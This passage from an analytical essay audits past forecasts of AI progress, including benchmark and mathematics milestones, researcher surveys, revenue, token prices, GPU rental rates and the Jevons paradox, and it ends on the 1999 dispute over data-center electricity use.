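Todd says some forecasts were too slow partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The panel's time-horizon forecasts seem to have leaned even further toward the old trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Reaching the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December would require doubling about every seven months, roughly the rate METR had estimated for 2019 to 2025. Doubling every four months, as horizons had more recently, would give 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast.

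Switching to the newest trend is also unreliable. After o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25% within a month, Epoch AI's analyst expected more than 50% by the end of 2025. He later attributed the overestimate partly to giving that jump too much weight. Relying on the newest trend would have worked much better in 2026.

Todd's other explanation is that people read benchmark gains linearly. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. This comparison fails near the top of a test, so a better measure is the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems failed. FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Adding the same number of points per month gives 70% by the end of September 2026, while multiplying the odds at the same monthly rate gives 91%, much nearer the recorded 94%. But the second method gives only 61% if the starting point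 is o3's 18.7%, so the choice of starting point mattered just as much as the choice of scale here.

Some LEAP answers can't be scored as probabilities. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics, including a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), pointed out that panelists had forecast the share of the panel that would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be ambiguous, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. The institute corrected the wording.

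### Researchers and mathematics

The largest errors concern mathematics. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to take nearly 30 years, until about 2054, to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Problem. AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

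Earlier panels had also put advanced mathematics far in the future. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median dates from the first two surveys. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. The date for matching the best contestants in the Putnam, an American university competition, moved from 2051 to 2027.

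Whether AI has reached the journal standard depends on whether proofs are enough or AI must also write the paper. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue during 2026. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra thought this surpassed her prediction in spirit, but several people doubted that AI could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. If proofs are enough, AI reached the standard in four years, compared with the 15 the 2022 panel expected.

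The same researchers were too optimistic about other tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021. Neither had happened when Alexander graded the survey in 2023. Of the 12 milestones whose timing could then be judged, six were early and six were late.

The 2022 survey did not show that balance, as all nine of the milestones achieved came earlier than expected. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI system beat professional poker players in 2019, but the median researcher predicted 2027. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a fairly hard task, whatever the current date. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date moved three years later. If Alexander's explanation is right, the 2016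 panel's good results were due in large part to the survey's timing.

Wording also has a large effect on the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task has moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the latest. The latest respondents gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation. An auditor who scores either of the latest dates has to score both, since the same people supplied them. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

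### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

The authors publish a reason for every grade and leave the original wording unchanged, but the partial grades leave them a lot of discretion. For the 2025 edition they recorded two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives a score of 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. Across all years, the same two methods give 48% and 67%.

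Neither figure measures skill, because the predictions have no probabilities and there is no baseline. The authors say they favor unlikely events, such as a particular takeover failing, for which a 50% hit rate would be impressive. Readers could check this only if someone had written down the odds beforehand.

The results by topic, for editions up to 2024, are more useful. Counting partly correct predictions as half, the authors scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on investment and on geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics scores are based on only four predictions each. Many of the misses were due to timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year, and by 2022 chips were at its center. They were also too early in predicting a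 training run costing more than $1 billion.

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The tournament and LEAP support much of this for benchmarks. Other records show people overestimating AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. The other four were all too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

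Much of the contradiction comes from how people pose and score the questions. A prediction that something will happen within a year can miss only by being too fast, so most lists of public predictions will make forecasters look overexcited. Scoring before the deadline makes them look too cautious. If AI passes a year-end forecast in July, scorers can already mark that forecast too low, but they can't mark a forecast too high until December. Todd scored end-of-2026 forecasts in October, and Cotra scored ten predictions for the year in August.

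Cotra's predictions show how to allow for this. Cotra gave five predictions an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and five a 20% chance, which implies five expected successes. By mid-August, about four had arguably come true, including a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. If successes arrived evenly, about three would have been expected by then. The actual pace was therefore about 1.3 times the predicted one, in line with Cotra's estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, though changing one disputed grade would change the result. Cotra also notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Planning a wedding, which is harder to specify, remained clearly out of reach.

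Numerical forecasts scored on a fixed date avoid both problems, so the AI Digest survey is the fairest test here. Its respondents' forecasts were too low for OSWorld, Cybench and revenue, too high for SWE-bench and public concern, and close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The respondents already expected rapid progress, so superforecasters or the public may still have underestimated it. The survey does show that a claim about "almost everyone" depends on whom the organisers asked. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better than those who expected them later.

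Which group expects more of AI also changes over time. In 2022, superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did, but in the spring of 2026 they predicted eight-hour time horizons by 2028, two years earlier than the date experts gave. Between those dates, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

Company leaders' errors look small mainly because Todd measures them in months. By Todd's account, what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. At the slow end, they were wrong by a factor of three, a larger multiple than the AI Digest survey's error on revenue. But a forecast that is months too early can still be more useful than one that is decades too late. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLaughlin (posting as "Aidan McLau") gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a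 Millennium Problem in 2025. The forecast failed, but AI solved a Millennium Problem nine months later, 28 years before the median researcher's date.

Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the typical forecast of 4%. The evidence that forecasters guessed too low is therefore strongest for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue.

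### When the recorded outcome changes

The verdict on revenue depends on figures that later changed. In September 2026, many news organizations reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was $20 billion too high on OpenAI's usual basis, because someone had adjusted the figure to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months.

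Superforecasters had expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of the year, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. If July's total included the same $20 billion, the corrected figure would be $80 billion, which is still below the forecast. But by September Anthropic had about $65 billion and OpenAI had $50 billion, for a total of $115 billion, so the forecast was too low even after the correction. The correction reduces the ratio of the actual total to the forecast from 1.5 to 1.3.

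A fair total should also count both companies' sales the same way. If Anthropic's figure fell by the same proportion as OpenAI's, it would be $46 billion and the total $96 billion, barely above the forecast. The verdict would change only if Anthropic's figure fell by more than 38%. Anthropic's $65 billion also exceeds the $38 billion that *AI 2027* gave its leading company for September, as would $46 billion.

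The correction makes Todd's own forecast look worse. His $225 billion for leading AI companies is about twice the corrected total for OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 1.7 times the uncorrected total, although his category may include other firms.

Nothing suggests that the $30.4 billion outcome for 2025 had the same fault, but even if it did, the median forecast would still have been too low. OpenAI supplied about $20 billion of the total. Reducing that amount by the same proportion would lower the total to $24.7 billion, which is 1.5 times the median forecast instead of 1.9 times.

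Benchmark results can also change after they are first recorded. Epoch AI initially recorded 66.3% as the 2025 outcome for OSWorld and later revised it to 72.6%, which increased the median respondent's error from about six points to nearly 13. OSWorld's maintainers had also rewritten most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

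## Price records: chip rental, price per token and the user's bill

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens sold. In 2026, the companies charged less per token but sold many more tokens. A forecast based only on price can therefore be accurate about price but still misjudge how much users spend.

### From the chip to the bill

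A cloud company buys chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and rents them out by the hour. An AI company rents the chips and uses them to produce tokens. Leaving aside staff and other overheads,

> cost per token = chip rent per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour

The customer then pays

> bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose the price per token falls to a tenth of its former level. The customer switches to a model that reasons at length before it answers, which uses 5x as many tokens per task, and also runs 4x as many tasks. The bill changes by a factor of 0.1 × 5 × 4, or 2, so it doubles. With unchanged usage, it would have fallen by 90%. The cost per task halves, so the pass-through from token price to task cost is ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.1, or 0.30.

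Real records rarely contain all three terms. According to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reposted by Coinlive, the average price of paid tokens fell from about 90 cents to 50 cents per million during 2026, while the number of tokens roughly doubled. Spending therefore rose by about 11%. The figures do not show whether customers ran more tasks or used more tokens per task.

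AI agents make that distinction harder to draw. In August 2026, agents used almost five times as many tokens as human users on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models. PPC Land reports that the agents' use had grown about fourteenfold since February. If human use had stayed constant, total traffic would have grown to about 4.4 times its February level. But OpenRouter counts tokens rather than tasks, and an hour of one agent's work may count as a single long task or as hundreds of short ones.

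### The price of a fixed capability

To measure price at fixed capability, Epoch AI picks a threshold score, such as the 33% that the original GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Among the models that scored at least that well, it keeps each one that was cheaper than every earlier one. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those prices to get the yearly fall.

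GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo passed the threshold at $15 in November 2023, Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50 in March 2024, and Phi 4 at $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted line falls 40x a year, while using only the first and last prices gives 27x, so the estimated rate of decline depends on the method even with the same data.

The range of 9x to 900x a year given in the first section comes from repeating this for six benchmarks and several thresholds. The 9x figure is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test, based on six prices over 18 months. The 900x figure is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, based on only four prices over seven months. In those seven months the lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 60-fold. The 900x comes from extending the trend line to a full year, so no buyer saw a 900-fold fall.

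The fast end also depends heavily on one model. Phi 4 scored 53%, exactly the threshold. If it had scored a point lower, the next qualifying models in Epoch AI's data would have given a fall of roughly 150x a year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

A price per token also leaves out how many tokens the model needs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the price of running a whole benchmark. They took the number of tokens each model had used from Epoch AI's records, and token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The prices cover April 2024 to October 2025 and come from the cheapest provider at each date. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

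> ln(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, score ÷ (1 − score). The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. In the main version, they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

For these models, the price fell 5x to 10x a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. On SWE-bench Verified the average fall was similar, but with only 21 prices the result is also compatible with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding slower falls than Epoch AI: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they had far more models per benchmark, and their data began later, so they missed any unusually fast falls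 in the market's first years.

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the regression for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to isolate the effect of algorithms. Competition between hosts should keep these models' prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a fall of about 3x a year, which they credit to algorithms. On a log scale, 3x is about two-thirds of a fivefold fall or half of a tenfold one. This figure is a residual, so it also includes anything else that lowered hosting prices, such as busier chips or thinner margins.

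Gundlach and colleagues also left out price increases, because most occurred when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. That is reasonable for 2024 and 2025, but in a year when chip rents rise, the same rule could remove increases that customers actually paid.

The average also combines very different rates of decline. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of 1.7 for those in the lowest. A company that needed a model to sort simple emails therefore gained little from the widely reported price falls.

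The cost of running the benchmarks did not fall. It stayed roughly flat on SWE-bench Verified and rose on GPQA Diamond, and a single SWE-bench run now costs thousands of dollars for some models. The number of tasks in a benchmark is fixed, so other parts of the bill must have grown enough to cancel the fall in the price of a given level of capability. They grew because evaluators kept moving to larger models that reason for longer.

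### Why list prices fall more slowly

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much slower price falls than either of these studies. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into economy (under $0.50 per million input tokens), mid-tier ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5). Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, a fall of 1.9x a year, and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The half-life for flagship models was 3.59 years, but time explained only 3% of the variation in their prices, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

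These results are compatible with the faster ones because Du did not hold quality fixed. Du tracked the price of whatever economy models companies were selling at the time, and those of 2026 are much better than those of 2023. Du's records also contain the faster rate. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and in February 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat it on most benchmarks, cost $0.10. That is a 300-fold fall in less than two years, or about 20-fold a year.

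Sorting models by price also limits how far the price in each tier can fall. The mid-tier range runs from $5 to $0.50, and a price that halved every 1.55 years would fall from the top to the bottom in about five years. Du's example of a mid-tier trend starts with GPT-4 at $30, six times the tier's upper limit. Without such early models, the measured fall would probably be slower.

| Measure | What stays fixed | Yearly change in price |
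|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | minimum benchmark score | falls 9x to 900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price per benchmark run | benchmark score | falls 5x to 10x |
| Du, economy list prices | price range | falls 1.9x |
| Du, mid-tier list prices | price range | falls 1.6x |
| Du, flagship list prices | price range | falls 1.2x, almost no trend |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of benchmarking current models | the set of questions | flat or rising |

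Which row to use depends on the forecast. Predicting when a firm can afford today's best model for a routine job requires one of the first two rows, while predicting the budget of a firm that always buys the newest model requires something closer to the last row.

Du also estimated how training costs relate to token prices. Across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price. Some of that increase may reflect quality rather than pass-through, because expensive training tends to produce a better model, for which customers will pay more. When Du compared models from the same company, the figure dropped to 0.13, though that sample had only 12 models.

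### The collapse that did not come

Chip rents fell for most of 2025, and many people expected them to keep falling. In October, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that the cloud software company Cast AI forecast a sharp decline in the coming quarters. Cast AI had found that one rental offer for the H100, an Nvidia Hopper-generation chip, cost 88% less than in January 2024. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, put the H100's fall at 64%, from $8 an hour to $2.85, but also quoted an index from the data company Silicon Data that had fallen only 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

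The forecasts rested on a sensible argument that customers should pay less for Hopper chips as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell did the same work more cheaply. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people questioned the need for a price index because they thought compute would get cheaper forever.

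SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the low point for one-year H100 contract prices in October 2025, the month of Cast AI's forecast. The table shows later prices.

| Source of prices | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| Silicon Data | H100 | just under $2 (early 2026) | nearly $3 (August 2026) |
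| Silicon Data | B200 (Blackwell) | just under $5 (early 2026) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August 2026) |
| Tunguz (2026) | Blackwell | $2.75 (February 2026) | $4.08 (April 2026) |

An auditor can roughly score the trend forecast using the Silicon Data figures from 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The 23% fall over nine months equals 29% a year. At that rate, a price of $2 at the start of 2026 would have fallen to about $1.63 by August, when the actual price was nearly $3. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 1.5. Cast AI gave no figure, so an auditor can score only the direction of its forecast, which was wrong.

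Data providers disagree about whether rents dipped before they rose. In data from Ornn, another company that tracks chip prices, rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter and recovered from April or May. SemiAnalysis shows H100 contract prices rising throughout that quarter, and Li reported increases of 15% to 20% across three generations of chips since January. The difference between contract and hourly prices could explain why SemiAnalysis disagrees with Ornn, but not why Silicon Data does, since it also tracks hourly prices. Silicon Data and Ornn may have sampled different cloud companies. Silicon Data (2025) also revised the history of its H100 index that December, which makes comparisons with older quotations unsafe.

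Reports can disagree even when they cite the same provider. These two describe a16z's presentation of Ornn's data in the autumn of 2026.

| Rise in rent since January 2026 | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) | Asianet Newsable |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 143% | 160% |
| B200 | 111% | 120% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 73% | 65% |
| H100 | 54% | 35% |
| A100 | 9% | a rise, no figure |

Asianet Newsable also gives the numbers 9% and 143%, but as the smallest and largest gaps between current rents and what a chip would cost if it lost value steadily over six years. The Russian article probably printed those gaps as price rises. This explanation does not fit perfectly, because if the six-year schedule started in January, each gap should be larger than the corresponding rise, and that is true for the H100 but not the H200. An auditor would need Ornn's original series to confirm which figures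 are right. In both versions, rents rose for every chip, which is enough to reject the forecast of a collapse.

Chip rents fell in November 2026. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a report in which an executive at one AI company said some multi-year rents had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. According to the same report, another AI company had leased Blackwell chips for up to 20% less than October's average. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* cites SemiAnalysis's figure of a 10% fall in contract prices for Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips that month.

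The 2025 forecasts were still wrong despite these falls. They covered the coming quarters, which had passed before rents fell, and a rent that rises 120% and then falls 40% is still 32% above where it started. But switching to a forecast of permanent scarcity in spring 2026 would have been the opposite mistake. SemiAnalysis came close to making it that spring when it wrote that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, which proved right for about half a year.

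### What the forecasts left out

The forecasters had counted the supply of new chips, which does lower rents, but had not allowed for demand growing even faster. If a chip shortage alone had raised rents, customers would have ended up using less compute. Instead, the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6x in a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate in the first section. Because quantity and price both rose, demand must have grown more than supply.

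Agents are the most likely source of that demand. An agent may call a model many times to complete one job, while a person's question triggers one reply. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), and the fourteenfold growth of agent traffic on OpenRouter supports it. SemiAnalysis also cites image and video generation, which uses many tokens too. OpenAI scaled back its video tool Sora in early 2026 to free compute for other services.

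Higher memory prices limited the supply of rental chips. Every AI server needs memory chips, and early in 2026 contract prices for two common kinds were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centers, so chips that forecasters had expected to reach the rental market did not arrive. Demand for H100s had already strengthened in late 2025, so memory prices probably amplified the rise in rental prices rather than starting it.

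Higher purchase prices explain only part of the rise in rents. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, had a list price of about $8,565 in March 2025, $13,250 earlier in 2026 and $16,000 later. The last increase was 21%, while the rent for the same card rose at least 65% during the year. That would be a pass-through of about 2.7, far more than an owner would need to recover the extra cost. The dates may not match exactly, and large buyers do not pay list prices. Still, most of the rent increase looks like the premium that owners can charge when chips are scarce. Nvidia took little of that premium on its main products, at least at first. SemiAnalysis wrote that memory had become six times as expensive in a year, while Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, had barely raised their prices.

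Power and grid connections also delayed data centers. Galabov lists them among the bottlenecks but does not estimate how much capacity they delayed, so an auditor can't yet tell how large their effect was.

AI companies renewed their leases on old H100s instead of returning them, and customers renting by the hour refused to give theirs up. By spring, cloud companies had already sold all the capacity due to open before August or September. With so much capacity under long contracts, few chips were left for anyone without one, so a small increase in demand could raise the hourly price a lot.

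Some of these signs were visible when the forecasts appeared. In November 2025, a16z's *Charts of the Week* reported that rents for the H100 and the older A100 had stabilized, and that customers of the cloud company CoreWeave were renewing H100 contracts at only 5% below the original price. This was a reason to doubt that rents would collapse, though it wasn't enough to predict the size of the 2026 rise. Crosley's article came out in December.

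All of these sources have commercial interests. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells price data, and a16z invests in AI companies. Cast AI sells software that moves customers' work to cheaper chips, and that software is more attractive when prices vary and fall.

### Why token prices fell while rents rose

Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026) reports an Axios analysis of two indexes, one of H100 rental prices and one of token prices. During 2026, rental prices rose, while token prices climbed in the summer and then fell sharply by November. Axios concluded that AI services were becoming steadily less profitable to provide.

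That does not follow from the two indexes, because they leave out the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour. If rent rises 50% and algorithms become three times as efficient, the cost of a given answer falls by half. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year is from before 2026 and may not have held, but any improvement above 50% would have lowered the cost in this example. Profit margins depend on whether prices fell faster than costs, and neither index measures costs per token.

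The token index averages what customers pay, so it falls when a company cuts its prices, but also when customers move to cheaper models, even if list prices stay the same. Both happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic fought a price war and businesses found that cheap open-weight models could do more of their work. To separate the two effects, an auditor could price a fixed basket of models at both dates and compare the change in its price with the change in the index.

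### Who bore the change

Spot buyers, who rent by the hour at the going rate, were the first to pay higher rents. Customers who had signed fixed contracts in 2024 or 2025 kept paying the old price until their contracts expired. Tunguz estimates that contract prices follow spot prices after about 90 days. CoreWeave raised its prices 20% in the spring of 2026, when the spot price of Blackwell chips had risen 48% in two months. That is a pass-through of 0.46, though CoreWeave also extended its minimum contract from one year to three, so customers who wanted flexibility got less for the new price.

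Companies that signed contracts late got less protection from them. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the hourly price to secure chips for years ahead. By November, the multi-year prices relayed by NOWnews had fallen further than Ornn's hourly price. Anyone who had locked in a spring price was now overpaying, and some had also rented more chips than they needed. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describe startups quietly trying to pass on their leases. At one event for trading such contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

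Large customers had the advantage for most of the year because they could order chips and memory years ahead, while startups and small cloud companies paid market prices. CloudPe, an Indian provider, told The New Indian Express that it had bought many of its chips before the surge and passed the saving on. But it expected cloud prices in India to rise 15% to 20% over the next 12 to 18 months.

Small customers then gained more from the fall in rents. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut the rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, closer to the bulk rates of Anthropic and Google. Musk has said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected ones. His account is hardly neutral, because SpaceX rents out chips and was looking for more,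 but the cuts Sen describes fit his claim that rents were falling for small groups.

Forecasters most expected old chips to lose value. Prices for older chips did rise less overall than prices for newer ones, and the A100's rose only slightly, but the increases did not follow age exactly. The H200 rose more than the newer B200 in both versions of Ornn's data. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its popularity may have come from large models that would not fit well on the H100. SemiAnalysis also found that training could still be better value on H100s, which helps explain why a cheaper successor did not make them worthless.

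A single "GPU price" is of little use for checking a forecast because prices vary so much. In the spring of 2026, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200 chips while Tunguz's market price for Blackwell was about $4. An auditor has to match the chip, the length of the contract and the size of the order before comparing prices from two dates.

### Rebound or ordinary growth?

When something becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows so much that total consumption of the underlying resource rises, the result is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

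The test is the price elasticity of demand, which is the pass-through from price to quantity. With an elasticity of ε,

> new bill ÷ old bill = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 + ε)

A 10x price drop cuts the user's bill by about two-thirds if the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, leaves it unchanged at −1, and raises it to 2.6 times its original level at −1.42. The last value comes from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), which presents it as confirmation of the Jevons paradox. But it was calculated from a simulated market in which the modeler halves the price, so it reflects the model's assumptions rather than observed customer behavior.

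While AI companies were cutting prices, models also became much better, agents appeared, and many businesses tried AI for the first time, so demand would have grown even at constant prices. Many writers still infer the rebound from growth alone. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* notes that AI companies' revenue soared during the price cuts, and concludes that a tenfold cut increased demand more than tenfold.

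In the a16z figures, the price fell from 90 to 50 cents and token use doubled. If the price cut caused all of that growth, the elasticity is −1.18, just enough for a Jevons paradox. If use would have grown 50% anyway, the price cut explains only a further 33% increase, and the elasticity is −0.49. Independent growth of 11% would bring the elasticity to −1, the threshold for the paradox.

Even the higher estimate leaves most of the growth in demand for chips unexplained. If algorithms become three times as efficient and companies pass the whole gain on to customers, an elasticity of −1.18 means that customers use 3.7x as many tokens. Each token takes a third of the compute, so demand for chips rises only about 1.2x. Chip capacity grew 2.6x in a year, and rents still rose. The Jevons paradox, which 聯合新聞網 suggests as the explanation for rising rents, can therefore be at most a small part of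 it, unless demand is far more elastic than the a16z figures imply.

Comparing cheap and expensive models does not give the elasticity either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that use varies little with price overall, although some very cheap models attract very heavy traffic. It treats the first result as a sign of inelastic demand and the second as some evidence for the Jevons paradox. But expensive models are usually better, so a comparison between models mixes customers' preference for quality with their response to price.

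*Demand for LLMs* (2025) argues that the first requirement is a price change on a model that otherwise stays the same. When a company cuts the price of such a model, the researcher compares its use before and after with that of similar models whose prices didn't change. This separates the effect of price from changes in quality and general growth. The researcher also has to check where the extra use came from, because customers who switch from a rival increase one model's traffic without increasing the market's, and OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market.

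Capacity limits can hide the effect of lower prices on use, and easing those limits can be mistaken for it. In April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent kept reaching their usage caps, so a lower price could not have led them to use more. When the company later added capacity, use could rise without any change in price. Use may also respond much less to price in the short run than in the long run, since firms need time to redesign their work around cheap tokens. A good test would therefore follow customers for many months, record when caps applied, and count tasks as well as tokens. New kinds of task would point to a rebound, but more tokens on the same tasks could just mean that the model reasons for longer.

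Until someone does this, the slowdown of late 2026 is the most informative evidence, because prices fell quickly and use did not rise in proportion. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports TechCrunch's finding, based on data from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp, that overall AI spending had stalled, partly because consumption had not kept up with the fall in token prices. Over that period demand was less elastic than a Jevons paradox requires, even without subtracting the growth that would have happened anyway. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος quotes Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, who found that spending slowed most among the companies that used AI most. These companies had learned to do much of their work with cheaper models, and the fall in prices finally affected their bills.

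## Electricity forecasts and the efficiency gains they left out

Growing use can cancel gains in energy efficiency, just as it can cancel price cuts in a customer's bill. Forecasts of data centers' electricity use go back to 1999, so auditors can check them over a much longer period than forecasts of AI prices. The quantity has three terms:

> electricity = computing work × energy per unit of work × building overhead

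Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a data center's building overhead. It is the total energy the data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and other services add 50% to the computing equipment's energy use, and the ratio can't fall below 1.

Growth in computing work drives electricity use up, and the other two terms have usually partly offset it. Suppose work triples while the energy per unit of work halves. Electricity use rises to 1.5 times its original level, but a forecaster who holds energy per unit of work fixed predicts 3 times, which is double the actual figure.

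### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8% of US electricity. They estimated that all computers and chips used 13%, and thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the debate that followed.

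Huber and Mills considered efficiency, writing that chips were much more efficient than before but that demand was growing faster. Their clearest error was in the starting value. Mills's underlying report gave a total of 295 TWh. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recalculated it item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* and got 36 TWh.

| Item | Mills (TWh) | Corrected (TWh) | Main correction |
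|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, instead of 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | several sites share a server, and each server uses less |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | energy per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, instead of 1,000 |
| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts each, and fewer hours online |
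| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | lower power per router |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | a fifth of the energy per computer |

They reduced the number of machines only for web servers. Most of the remaining error was in the energy each machine used.

National statistics already gave reason to doubt Mills's estimate that office, telephone and network equipment used 13% of US electricity. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, pointed out that US electricity sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year since, while internet use soared. Koomey's fuller count put the equipment's share at about 3%. Mills replied that official surveys hid much of the equipment in a category called "other". According to Koomey, nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting adjustment unrelated to computers. Mills's report had been published by the Greening Earth Society,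 an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association, where Mills was science adviser.

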